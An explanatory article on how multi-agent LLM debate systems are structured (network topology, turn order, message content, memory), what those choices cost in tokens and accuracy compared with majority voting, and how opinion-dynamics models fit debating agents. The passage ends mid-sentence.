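# Interaction structures in multi-agent debate: who hears whom, in what order, and what they pass on

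## What an interaction structure is

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which two or more AI agents discuss the same task over several rounds and may revise their answers. An agent is normally one instance of a language model with its own prompt and message history. Agents running on the same model can still disagree, because a language model generates text partly at random and so gives different answers on different runs. Debate is practical because it needs no retraining or access to a model's internals, only the ability to send the model text and read its replies.

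The interaction structure of a debate is the set of rules for who reads whom, when each agent writes, and what each message contains. The topology is the network of who can read whom. The schedule determines when agents write. Under a simultaneous schedule, all agents write at once in each round, and under a sequential one, they write one after another. The message format determines what agents send, which may be the full text of an answer, a summary, the bare answer, a confidence score or a vector of numbers.

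Researchers have not agreed on what counts as multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, uses its own definition, which requires at least two AI agents that work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single agent criticising its own draft, one-way feedback, and pipelines whose agents do different subtasks and pass the results along. "Debate" also refers to an older proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018) for checking the safety of powerful AI, in which agents argue and humans assess the argument. Multi-agent debate has no human judge and usually aims for a more accurate answer.

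### The standard procedure

The usual starting point is the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which runs as follows.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it without seeing anyone else's work.
2. The program running the debate pastes the other agents' replies, in full, into each agent's next prompt. For school mathematics the prompt tells the agent to use those solutions as additional information and to answer again.
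3. Each agent writes a new reply. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
4. If the agents still disagree when the rounds run out, the majority answer wins.

In their own illustration, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent finds the correct answer, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595, in round 1. The other guesses the number of rubies and answers 225. In round 2, after reading the correct solution, it accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 in round 3. So an agent can adopt part of a solution it reads and still get the rest wrong, and reading it a second time may help.

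Du and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, but their agents usually converged. They describe the agents as rather agreeable and suspect that training on human feedback made them so. Prompts that encouraged an agent to trust its own solution made the debates longer. To limit computation, most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as round 1.

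This structure has a fully connected topology (every agent reads every other agent's messages), a simultaneous schedule and a full-text message format. Each of these is a choice, though most later systems have kept the fully connected topology and the full-text messages.

### Notation

Motger and colleagues write the topology as a directed graph G = (V, E). V is the set of agents and E is the set of links, where a link (u, v) means agent u can send messages to agent v. The schedule determines E(t), the links in use at step t. A message from u to v at step t is m(u→v, t), and the format is a function f that turns what u wrote into what v receives. Agent v gets the full text if f leaves the message unchanged, or a summary if f shortens it. M(t) is the record an agent may consult when it writes, usually just the messages of the current debate.

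The notation is useful because it shows how little may separate two designs. ChatEval, a system whose agents evaluate text, comes in three versions, each with three debaters. One version has the debaters speak in turn. Another has them all write at once, over the same six links. The last version adds a summariser, which receives a link from each debater and so brings the total to nine. The underlying models, the personalities and the final decision rule stay the same. (For speaking in turn, Motger and colleagues put the size of E(t) at one. A speaker with two listeners strictly uses two links, so this is better read as one speaker at a time.)

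Density measures how full a network is: the number of links divided by the largest number possible. With n agents and directed links,

D = |E| / (n(n − 1)).

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li et al., 2024) assumes that every link runs both ways and counts each pair once, which gives D = 2|E| / (n(n − 1)) and the same value. A fully connected network has density 1. A ring, in which each agent reads two neighbours, has density 2/(n − 1). That is 2/3 with four agents, which is hardly sparse, 2/5 with six and 2/7 with eight. "Ring" can also mean a one-way circle in which each agent reads only its predecessor, which halves the density.

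Two networks with the same density can work quite differently. For example, four agents joined by three two-way links have a density of 1/2 whether the links form a star or a chain. In the star, the agent in the middle reaches everyone in one round, while in the chain a message takes three rounds to get from one end to the other. Centrality is how well placed an agent is to reach the others, and its simplest measure is the agent's number of links.

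### One question in two networks

Suppose four agents, A to D, are asked how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. Agent A correctly answers 205. B and C both ignore the 40 minutes and answer 245. D subtracts the smaller number of minutes from the larger and answers 275. In round 2 each agent reads the following, with the working attached.

| Agent | Own answer in round 1 | Reads when fully connected | Reads in the ring A–B–C–D–A |
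|---|---|---|---|
| A | 205 | B: 245, C: 245, D: 275 | B: 245, D: 275 |
| B | 245 | A: 205, C: 245, D: 275 | A: 205, C: 245 |
| C | 245 | A: 205, B: 245, D: 275 | B: 245, D: 275 |
| D | 275 | A: 205, B: 245, C: 245 | A: 205, C: 245 |

The fully connected round carries twelve messages and the ring eight. What happens next depends on how the agents treat what they read.

Suppose the agents check the solutions they read and adopt any they find correct. If they are fully connected, B, C and D all see A's solution and switch to 205. In the ring, B and D switch, but C hasn't read a correct solution and stays at 245. The vote is still correct, three to one, and C can switch in round 3 after reading B's or D's solution.

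Now suppose the agents ignore the working and adopt the most common answer they can see, counting their own. If they are fully connected, every agent sees two votes for 245 and adopts it, so the right answer, 205, disappears. In the ring, A sees three different answers and keeps its own. The group still votes for 245, but 205 survives and another agent could adopt it later. Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. Here it spreads a popular mistake through the same links that spread A's good working earlier, so the best topology depends on how the agents use what they read.

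### What the reading costs

Providers of language models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and most of the tokens in a debate are text that the agents read. If there are eight agents and each message is 300 tokens long, each agent in a fully connected round reads seven messages, for a total of 8 × 7 × 300 = 16,800 tokens. In a ring, each agent reads two messages, for a total of 8 × 2 × 300 = 4,800 tokens.

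The gap widens as the group grows. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) gives n(n − 1) messages for a fully connected round and at most nk for a network in which each agent reads at most k others. With sixteen agents, the totals become 72,000 and 9,600. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in groups of up to 30. In debate, the total amount of text agents read grew faster than the number of agents, but it grew only in proportion to that number when agents corrected themselves alone.

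Real savings are smaller than these figures because agents also read the question and their instructions, and round 1 contains no messages to cut. With six agents, a ring removes 60% of the messages, but Li and colleagues measured input-token savings of 41.5% and 43.6% on two sets of math problems.

The number of rounds affects token use as much as the number of links does. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) describes debates of this shape, with eight agents reading two peers each. The full version lasts 14 rounds, and agents read their peers' messages in 13 of them. At 300 tokens a message, that would come to 62,400 tokens, against 9,600 for the short version, which stops at round 3. The total grows faster if every prompt repeats the earlier rounds, as prompts often do. Three rounds of reading in the ring then take 4,800 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 28,800 tokens, more than a single fully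 connected round.

Arranging agents in a ring may save little, because information travels slowly around it and the agents can need more rounds to agree. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), groups of GPT agents and groups of Gemini agents needed so many extra rounds in a ring that the savings were minimal.

### The test: does communication beat a vote?

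Taking the majority answer from several agents helps even if they never communicate. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time. A debate among these agents that scores 78% has therefore added nothing, even though it beats each agent alone. The baseline that any debate has to beat is this independent vote, the most frequent answer among agents that have not communicated.

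*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formally compares debate with independent voting. Agent i first gives an independent answer, y(i, 0), and its answer after t rounds of reading its neighbours' previous answers is y(i, t). The debate's output is the majority answer among the y(i, T), where T is the last round. When T = 0, this is the independent vote. The value of communication is the difference in accuracy between the debate and that vote. In the paper's experiments, voting accounted for most of the gain that others had credited to debate.

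The published version of the standard procedure, by Du, Li and colleagues (2024), shows why the baseline matters. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, the independent vote 75.0% and debate 81.8%, so voting alone accounted for 8.0 of the 14.8 points that debate gained over one agent. On school mathematics, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, so voting accounted for half the gain. The uncertainty on the vote and debate scores runs from 2.3 to 3.9 points, so debate's four-point advantage over the vote in school mathematics could easily be chance. The 2023 version reported 69.0% for the vote on arithmetic. Correcting that baseline cut the apparent benefit of communication from 12.8 points to 6.8.

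A fair test also starts both sides from the same answers, because luck in round 1 can outweigh the effect of a network. Li and colleagues generate the first answers once and reuse them under every topology. *SVR-MAD* (2026) does the same for each debate method it compares, and reports messages and tokens as well as accuracy. The vote may still be at a disadvantage, because three agents debating for two rounds produce six answers. A stricter baseline would use the debate's whole token budget to generate more independent answers.

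### What each kind of evidence can establish

Reviews show which structures researchers have built and which they have neglected, but not how well those structures work. Pooling the reported results does not reliably show this either. Motger and colleagues estimate that any debate reflects about a dozen interacting design decisions, and comparing accuracy across studies is unreliable when researchers leave some of those decisions unstated.

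*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two mathematical models in which agents update their beliefs by the rules of probability. One gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote, and the other implies that debate does not change expected accuracy. The results are compatible because the models start from different assumptions. Each result follows with certainty from its model's assumptions, but the models do not establish whether real agents satisfy them.

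*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) considers parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. When each agent can produce only a short run of text, agents that pass partial results along can solve the problem exactly, while a majority vote would need a number of agents that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. The proof shows that communication can help a great deal, but because it concerns a single task, it doesn't show how much communication would help on a medical question.

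Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes a design that compares five structures, one of them with no communication, while keeping the agents, degree of randomness, length limit and final voting rule the same. If accuracy differs by more than chance would explain, the structure is responsible. The result is established only for the models and questions tested, and many debate experiments used small models or models that developers have since replaced.

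Transcripts show what passed between agents. In one that Du and colleagues print, the agents must work out the true size of a concert audience, given that someone overstated it by 20% when reporting it as 48. One agent correctly answers 40 and the other answers 38.4. In round 2 the first agent declares the other's solution incorrect, then repeats the other's calculation and gives up its own right answer. An accuracy score would not reveal this sequence. But a transcript cannot show how often such things happen, and an agent's stated reason for changing its mind may not be what changed it. Working systems also give limited evidence. They show whether a structure works on real tasks and within real budgets, but they don't measure what communication added unless someone also runs the same tasks without it.

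## What reviews of published debate systems show

The fullest count of debate designs comes from a review that Motger and colleagues published in July 2026. It classifies 151 designs from 141 studies, some of which propose or test more than one design. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, yielded 11 suitable papers. The reference lists of those papers led to 12 more, and later papers citing the early ones supplied the remaining 118. The reviewers ran the first two searches in March 2025 and the last in July 2025, so their counts describe the literature up to mid-2025.

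Two reviewers independently judged nearly every candidate paper. Their agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a field with no agreed definition of its subject, but it covers only the decision to include a paper. A single reviewer then recorded each paper's design, so agreement on the classifications behind the shares below was not measured. Misclassifying one design changes a share by 0.7 percentage points, which hardly matters for a share of 72.2% but does matter for the 3.3% of designs (five in total) that divide agents into groups.

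| Choice | Most common option | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Fully connected, 72.2% | Structured network such as a chain or star, 23.2%; groups, 3.3% |
| Changes to the topology during debate | None (static), 88.7% | Some (dynamic), 9.9% |
| Schedule | Simultaneous, 47.0% | Sequential, 42.4%; a mixture, 8.0% |
| Message content | Verbatim, 86.1% | Summarised, 10.6% |
| Memory | The current debate, 94.7% | Outside sources, 6.0%; earlier debates, 2.7%; the model's own parameters, 2.0% |

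The memory shares add up to more than 100% because a design can count under several headings.

Motger and colleagues describe these majorities as a single recurring pattern, but separate majorities need not belong to the same designs. The review places 27.8% of designs outside the fully connected category, 11.3% outside the static one, 13.9% outside the verbatim one and 5.3% outside the one for memory of the current debate. These exceptions total 58.3% if no design is counted twice, so at least 41.7% of designs combine all four defaults, though some of these may also use another kind of memory. The review's conclusion adds simultaneous schedules to the pattern, but the evidence for this is much weaker because sequential debate is nearly as common. Based on the published shares alone, anywhere from none to 47.0% of designs could fit the five-part pattern.

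### The network shapes

The table below compares the shapes in the review, each with fifteen agents, the group size that *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses for its tree. Two agents that read each other count as two links, and a step is one round of reading.

| Shape | Who reads whom | Links | Fewest steps for an answer to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Everyone reads everyone | 210 | 1 |
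| Five groups of three | Agents read their own group, then summaries from the other groups | 30, plus the summaries | 2 |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 14 | 14 from the first agent; later agents' answers never reach everyone |
| One-way ring | As in the chain, and the first agent reads the last | 15 | 14 |
| Star | The centre reads all the others, and they read the centre | 28 | 2 |
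| Two-way tree | Each agent reads its parent and its two children | 28 | 6 between the farthest agents |
| Three layers of five | Each layer reads the layer before it | 50 | 2 to the last layer; agents in the same layer never read one another |
| Two sides, of seven and eight | Each agent reads everyone on the other side | 112 | 2 |

These step counts are minimums. Agents normally send only their own current answer, so a solution spreads beyond its first reader only if that reader adopts or mentions it.

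Fewer links don't always mean fewer messages to read. For fifteen agents' first answers to reach every other agent, a one-way ring needs fourteen rounds of fifteen messages, or 210 in total. A fully connected network carries the same number in one round. A star needs only 28 messages, but the central agent must condense fourteen answers and its own into one message.

*Exchange-of-Thought* (2023) compares four of these shapes and gives higher counts. With n agents, the messages received in a round total n² in a fully connected network, 3n − 2 in a star, 2n in a ring and 7(n − 1)/2 in a tree. For fifteen agents, the totals are 225, 43, 30 and 49. The first three counts are higher only because each agent also rereads its own last message. The tree's formula allows seven messages for every parent with its two children, so it counts agents in the middle levels twice, once as a parent and once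 as a child.

### Where a wrong agent does most damage

In a fully connected network, a wrong agent shows its mistake to all the others at once. But each of them also reads thirteen other answers, and if one agent fails to reply, the rest can still read one another.

The 72.2% share for this shape includes every two-agent debate, because Motger and colleagues count them all as fully connected. Two agents who read each other have no other shape available. Three agents have little more choice, because a two-way ring of three is already fully connected. The standard procedure of Du and colleagues mostly used three agents. The review doesn't break the share down by group size, so readers can't tell how many researchers could have used a sparse network but chose not to.

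Dividing agents into groups delays the spread of a mistake. *GroupDebate* (2024) splits the agents into random groups and the debate into stages, each usually two rounds long. Every agent first answers alone, then reads the full replies of its own group. At the start of the next stage, it reads a summary of each group's last round. After the final stage, all the agents vote. A wrong agent can therefore mislead only its own group at first. If it does, the other agents may then read its mistake in the summary as the view of a whole group.

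The point of the grouping is to save tokens. For n agents in g groups, debating for T rounds over s stages, the reading grows roughly as

n²T/g + nsg.

The first term, for replies within groups, falls as the groups get smaller, and the second, for summaries, rises as the number of groups grows. Their sum is lowest when g = √(nT/s). With eight agents, four rounds and two stages, that means four groups of two. The formula gives 128 units of reading for this arrangement and 160 for two groups of four, a saving of 20%. In the experiment with these settings, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four, and *GroupDebate* reports 17% higher accuracy for the pairs. The smaller saving is expected because the formula ignores constant factors and the text of the question.

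Grouping the agents reduced token use by up to 51.7% compared with ordinary debate and raised accuracy by up to 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. All the experiments used one version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since superseded. Agents in groups read full replies from their own members, while agents in ordinary debate read summaries of everyone's replies, so the accuracy gain may have come from the smaller audiences or from the fuller text.

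In a chain, the damage from an agent's mistake depends on its position. The first agent's mistake can reach all fourteen agents after it. The last agent's mistake reaches no other agent, but it ruins the result if the system uses the last answer as its output. An agent in the middle can also lose a correct answer from an earlier agent, because messages have no other route. *Counterfactual Graph* limits these effects by shuffling the order on every run and taking a vote at the end. A one-way ring also forces each message through a single successor, but an agent in the ring can eventually read the consequences of its own mistake. In a two-way ring, messages can avoid a bad agent by going in the other direction.

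Motger and colleagues appear to cite the wrong paper for rings. They credit networks of neighbours to Liang and colleagues (2024), but elsewhere in the review they describe that system as having agents argue "tit for tat" before a judge. They probably meant Li and colleagues, whose study of sparse networks they cite correctly a few lines later. The doubtful reference is also one of four they offer as evidence that structured networks can compete with fully connected ones.

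A star structure concentrates risk in the central agent. That agent can compare one agent's wrong answer with thirteen others, but if it is wrong itself, it passes the error to all the other agents, who have no other source.

Trees spread this risk over several levels. In *Counterfactual Graph*, eight agents at the bottom feed four, which feed two, which feed one, so an answer takes three steps to reach the top. A wrong agent at the bottom supplies only one of the two answers its parent reads from other agents, while a wrong agent just below the top can also discard the work of the six agents beneath it. Answers in this tree move only upward, so the agents at the bottom get no feedback on theirs.

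The review's example of a tree is *Tree-of-Debate* (2025), a system for comparing scientific papers, but it does not fit the category because its tree arranges topics rather than agents. Two agents each represent a paper and argue over which is better on some topic. Each node is a round of debate, and each branch takes the discussion to a subtopic. In the review's notation, where nodes stand for agents, the two debaters form a fully connected pair, so a mistake by one reaches the other immediately, whatever the size of the tree.

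### One system, three shapes

The two remaining shapes, layers and opposed sides, are easiest to see in *M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024), a three-stage system for evaluating machine translation.

1. The system assesses a translation separately for accuracy, fluency, style and terminology, marking the errors of each kind.
2. Where it finds an error, two agents debate the assessment, one starting in favour and the other against. Either may switch sides. If they still disagree after the last round, the original assessment stands.
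3. A judge collects the four results, removes duplication and produces the overall evaluation.

Motger and colleagues use this system to illustrate both a star and a network of two opposed sides, and each description fits a different part of it. The judge is the centre of a star, but it receives messages from the debaters and sends none back, so its mistakes spoil the output without misleading any debater. The opposed sides are pairs of agents, and a pair has the same links whether it is called two-sided or fully connected.

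The distinction matters only in larger teams, where a mistake goes first to opponents, who have good reason to attack it, and teammates learn of it only through what the opponents write. Assigning positions also adds a wrong agent to the debate when one side has to defend a false answer.

The three stages are also layers, but the review attributes them to the wrong method. It credits the pipeline of "dimension partition, intra-dimension debate, and final aggregation" to AgentPrune, when it is the pipeline of M-MAD. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, which scores the links in an existing network and deletes the weak ones in a single operation. This mistake in the text doesn't necessarily mean the review's counts are wrong too, but it is a concern because the catalogue depends on a single reader per paper.

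Layers protect against a wrong agent as long as each layer contains several agents, because the next layer can compare their answers. A layer with only one agent lacks this protection, since all information must pass through that agent. Later layers also cannot send corrections back, so an early mistake may remain in the record even after a later agent has noticed it.

### Schedules, messages and memory

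Sequential debates may use a fixed order, a random order or a coordinator that chooses the next speaker. The review notes that early answers can anchor later ones, but few studies vary the order. Mixed schedules alternate between sequential and simultaneous turns, for instance by having agents work independently before they discuss.

Debate schedules described as sequential or asynchronous can work much like simultaneous ones. As Feng and colleagues describe M-MAD, the second debater writes after the first, but both statements join the shared history only for later rounds, so the second debater hasn't read the first's statement when it writes. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, describes its agents as working asynchronously, but each reads only messages from previous rounds, so information flows in nearly the same way as in a simultaneous schedule.

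Verbatim messages often include additions such as a confidence score or a judge's rating. Where messages are summarized, a separate agent may write the summaries. A few designs instead filter messages, dropping replies that are poor or too similar. Only one design in the review sends vectors instead of words.

The 94.7% of designs that keep a memory of the current debate differ in how much of it they keep. Some put every earlier argument into the next prompt. The agents in *L-MAD* see only the two most recent turns, and those in *GroupDebate* see only the last round or the last set of summaries. This choice affects how long a mistake can circulate. A wrong answer from round 1 remains visible to agents that see the full record, but it drops out of the shorter records unless an agent repeats it.

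Rarer kinds of memory include outside sources, such as medical guidelines and databases that agents consult during the debate, and records of earlier debates, such as a stored list of past errors. A few systems train the model on previous debates, which changes the model and adds nothing to the prompt. Each of these methods can supply facts that no agent had at the start, which rearranging the same agents cannot do.

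### Convention or comparison?

Motger and colleagues conclude that the usual pattern became standard by convention, not through systematic comparison. They base this partly on finding only a few studies that tested the defaults against alternatives, of which they cite three. They did not count such comparisons across all 141 studies or record why researchers chose their designs.

The conclusion is plausible, but convention is not the only explanation. Passing on the full text takes no extra work, a debate that carries nothing over from previous sessions is easier to reproduce, and small groups leave few networks to choose from. How the review selected studies may also have favoured the usual pattern. Its definition of debate excludes one-way feedback and pipelines of separate subtasks, where chains, trees and layers are most natural. Most of the studies were included because they cite earlier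 debate papers, and they may well have copied those papers' arrangements.

An earlier review, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), supports the complaint about missing comparisons. It covered work from 2023 to February 2025 and found few papers that compared one multi-agent system with another. Most used only a single agent as the baseline. Many also gave no standard errors, so readers couldn't tell whether a small improvement was due to chance.

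Tillmann's review can neither confirm nor contradict the percentages, because it contains no count of designs or even of the studies it includes. Motger and colleagues criticise it for this and for relying exclusively on an AI-assisted search tool. The second criticism is mistaken, because Tillmann used such a tool, Elicit, but also searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, mapped citations and read the selected papers.

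The two reviews disagree about how to classify designs. Tillmann borrows from older research on multi-agent systems, distinguishing hierarchical from non-hierarchical structures and fixed from dynamic ones, and adds a class for nested groups. Tillmann also counts whether the agents run on the same model as part of the topology, while Motger and colleagues, in the 2026 review, treat it as a property of the participants. They classify *GroupDebate* under groups, and Tillmann classifies it under ways of shortening the chat history. Both are reasonable, since the method changes who reads whom and how much text they read. But anyone counting designs by category has to choose one, and the choice determines whether the results of *GroupDebate* look like evidence about networks or about summaries. Tillmann correctly describes AgentPrune as a method for pruning redundant links.

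A design's popularity is poor evidence of its merit. Researchers may copy a weak design because it is familiar, and a good one may be rare because it is new or difficult to build. Counting designs also cannot separate one choice from the others made with it. Motger and colleagues estimate that a debate involves about a dozen choices. Twelve choices with only two options each would give 4,096 possible designs. The review covers 151, and researchers did not choose them to represent the possibilities evenly.

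In Tillmann's summary of research on group size, some studies found that accuracy peaked at three or four agents, while Du and colleagues saw gains up to seven and *GroupDebate* up to eight. These studies also used different tasks, prompts and networks, any of which may explain the disagreement.

Feng and colleagues tested their system with parts removed, and their results are a reason to be cautious about inferring a design's merit from its popularity. They scored each version by its agreement with human ratings of Chinese–English translations, using GPT-4o mini throughout. The full system scored 0.808. Removing the division into four kinds of error lowered the score by 0.041, while removing the debate lowered it by only 0.006. They also tried three debate procedures from other papers on an existing evaluator that considered all the errors together. Its score fell from 0.784 without debate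 to 0.665, 0.712 and 0.728 with the three procedures.

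## Mathematical models of influence between agents

Mathematical models can show how a network affects its agents' opinions, but only by reducing each agent to a number and everything it reads to a rule for changing that number. Social scientists devised the best-known rules to describe people, and several research groups have now fitted these rules to discussions among language models, with mixed success.

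### Averaging

Morris DeGroot's model of 1974 assumes that agents average. Let x(i, t) be the probability that agent i gives to the right answer after t rounds of reading. Its next opinion is

x(i, t+1) = Σⱼ w(i, j) x(j, t),

where w(i, j) is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, each agent's weights (including the one on itself) add up to 1, and an agent puts no weight on anyone it cannot read. So the topology determines which weights can be above zero, and the agents' trust in one another determines the rest.

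Suppose four agents give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and each weighs itself and its neighbours equally.

| Network | Opinions after one round of reading | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ring | Informed agent 0.50, its two neighbours 0.50, the agent opposite 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Star, informed agent at the centre | Centre 0.45, the others 0.60 | 0.54 |
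| Star, informed agent at the edge | Informed agent 0.60, centre 0.45, the others 0.30 | 0.42 |

In the fully connected network, every agent computes the same average, 1.8/4 = 0.45, and nothing changes after that. In the ring, each agent averages three numbers. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks to a third of its size each round, from 0.6 to 0.2, then to 0.067 and 0.022, as the opinions approach the same 0.45. Larger rings converge more slowly. With twelve agents, the most persistent differences shrink by only about 9% a round.

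The star settles on a different value, which can be calculated from a weighted total of the opinions. The central agent's opinion counts four times and each edge agent's counts twice. A round of averaging leaves this total unchanged. The centre divides by four and each edge agent divides by two, so the weights cancel the divisions. What remains is the centre's old opinion four times and each edge agent's twice, which is the same total as before. Once everyone agrees on some value X, the total is 10X. With the informed agent at the centre, the total is 4 × 0.9 + 2 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 5.4, so X is 0.54. With that agent at the edge, the total is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 4.2, so X is 0.42.

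The same reasoning applies to any connected two-way network in which agents weigh themselves and their neighbours equally. An agent's influence, the weight of its starting answer in the group's final answer, is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. In a regular network, where all agents have the same number of neighbours, influence is equal and the group converges to the plain average of the starting answers. Adding links while keeping the network regular usually speeds up convergence.

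If the question has only two possible answers, the group favours the right one if it ends at 0.54 but the wrong one if it ends at 0.45 or 0.42. An independent vote would also fail here, because three of the four agents start by favouring the wrong answer. But the star helps only because the informed agent is at the centre. If one agent starts at 0.1 and the others at 0.7, the star reaches 0.46 with the mistaken agent at the centre and 0.58 with it at the edge. A designer would have to know in advance which agent should be at the centre, which is why some experimenters have put a stronger model there.

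Real debates also stop long before the limit, since the standard procedure usually allows a single round of reading. After one round in the star with an informed centre, the three edge agents are at 0.60 and would vote for the right answer, while the centre has dropped to 0.45 and would choose the wrong one. A system that uses the central agent's answer would therefore do worse at that point than one that takes a vote.

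### A pull back to the starting opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 makes agents stubborn:

x(i, t+1) = s Σⱼ w(i, j) x(j, t) + (1 − s) x(i, 0).

The number s is the agent's susceptibility to others. At s = 1 this is DeGroot's model, and at s = 0 the agent never moves. With s = 0.5, the fully connected group settles after one round, with the informed agent at 0.675 and the other three at 0.375. The average is still 0.45, but the agents never agree. In the ring, the informed agent ends at about 0.69, its neighbours at 0.39 and the agent opposite at 0.33. So stubborn agents end up further apart in a sparser network.

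Both models are easy to test because an average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs. Under either model, agents who start between 0.3 and 0.9 can never reach 0.95 or fall to 0.2. If language models end up outside their starting range, something other than averaging must be moving them.

### How well language models fit

The most favourable evidence comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five agents, each starting with a different attitude from strongly positive to strongly negative, spent 20 rounds discussing a deliberately empty topic, what kind of person "Noah" is. A sentiment-detection program scored each message, and the researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the sequence of scores. They ran one version of the experiment for each model of opinion. In the Friedkin-Johnsen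 version, the agents' prompts also included their initial opinions.

The fit varied widely between language models. For groups of identical agents, the total error under DeGroot's model was 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3, 0.107 for Qwen2.5, and 1.10 for Mistral Large. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also fit DeepSeek V3 best and Mistral Large worst. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so the agents kept little of their starting opinions.

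This result is limited evidence of averaging, for several reasons. The prompt told agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to an instruction to average. The DeGroot fit used 20 free weights to match 95 opinions, and the study did not test whether those weights could predict a new discussion. Total error also depends on how much the opinions move, so a group that quickly agrees and then stops changing its opinions will fit an averaging model almost perfectly, whatever caused the agreement.

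The individual weights look especially unreliable. When He and colleagues put five different language models in one discussion, DeepSeek V3 placed a weight of 0.76 on Qwen2.5 in the DeGroot fit and zero in the Friedkin-Johnsen fit. The prompts differed, so part of the gap may reflect a real change in influence, but the two fits give opposite answers about whether Qwen2.5 influences DeepSeek V3.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, ran a harder test. They had 30 agents post about climate change, vaccines or gun control on random networks, some of them with hubs or separate communities. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family. The researchers fitted eight models of opinion to some of the discussions and used them to predict others. One of these adds a fixed opinion b that attracts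 every agent:

next opinion = λₐ × (average of opinions read) + λ₀ × (starting opinion) + λ_b × b.

The three weights add up to 1. On this scale opinions run from −1, against, to 1, in favour.

Adding the shared bias b cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The pull towards the starting opinion had almost no effect. Its fitted weight never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. The weight on the bias ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, and the weight on neighbours' opinions from 0.004 to 0.17. Most of the remaining weight was on the agent's own current opinion. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely changed the errors. For several combinations of model and topic, equations that left out neighbours gave the best predictions on one of the error measures.

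Suppose a shared bias also pulls the four agents in the example towards 0.2, with a weight of 0.25, and nothing pulls them towards their starting opinions. They all end at 0.2 in every network, whichever agent is at the centre, although none of them started there. The network still affects their opinions along the way. After three rounds the fully connected group is at about 0.31 and the star with the informed centre is at about 0.34, but this difference disappears if the discussion is long enough. So when such a bias is strong, rearranging the links mainly changes how the agents reach an answer that the underlying model was already biased towards.

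However, the bias term may not represent a belief. Probine and colleagues warn that it could also absorb effects of the prompt, the language typical of a topic and the method of scoring stances. They tested each combination of model and topic on only eight held-out starting conditions. Their time steps are not debate rounds, so we cannot infer from the fitted weights how quickly a bias would take over in an ordinary debate.

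An earlier experiment had separated some of these effects by keeping the network as small as possible. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Leaving aside the decay of each effect over time, they modelled an agent's change of opinion as

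Δx = α(x_peer − x) + β₁(b − x) + β₂(2 − x) + β₃(x_first − x).

The first term is the influence of the other agent. The other terms are a pull towards the model's default view of the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement (2 means strong agreement), and, for the second speaker only, a pull towards the first speaker's opening position. To distinguish the default view from the tendency to agree, the researchers also used each statement in a negated form, because an agent that agrees both that vaccinations are necessary and that they are not is showing that tendency.

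In most of the six language models, the default view had the largest effect, followed by the other agent. Opinions usually settled within one or two exchanges. The estimated default largely matched what the model answered when asked alone, which is good evidence that the pull towards the default was not just a by-product of discussion. After one model was trained further on strongly opinionated messages about climate change, the point its agents converged towards moved accordingly.

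### Opinions that leave the starting range

A shared bias can carry agents outside the range of their starting opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) looked for this effect in a medical task with right answers. Three identical agents read a list of symptoms, picked their top five from 42 diseases and gave each a probability. They then revised their answers for five rounds in a one-way ring, passing on their predictions and a short explanation. The experiment used ten cases, three runs of each, and three language models.

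In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the right diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent had reported at the start. Probabilities moved more than 0.10 beyond the agents' starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The models differ much less at a threshold of 0.02, which all three exceeded in about three quarters of runs.

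To account for this, the researchers gave each agent a hidden anchor bᵢ, an opinion of its own that need not match its first answer:

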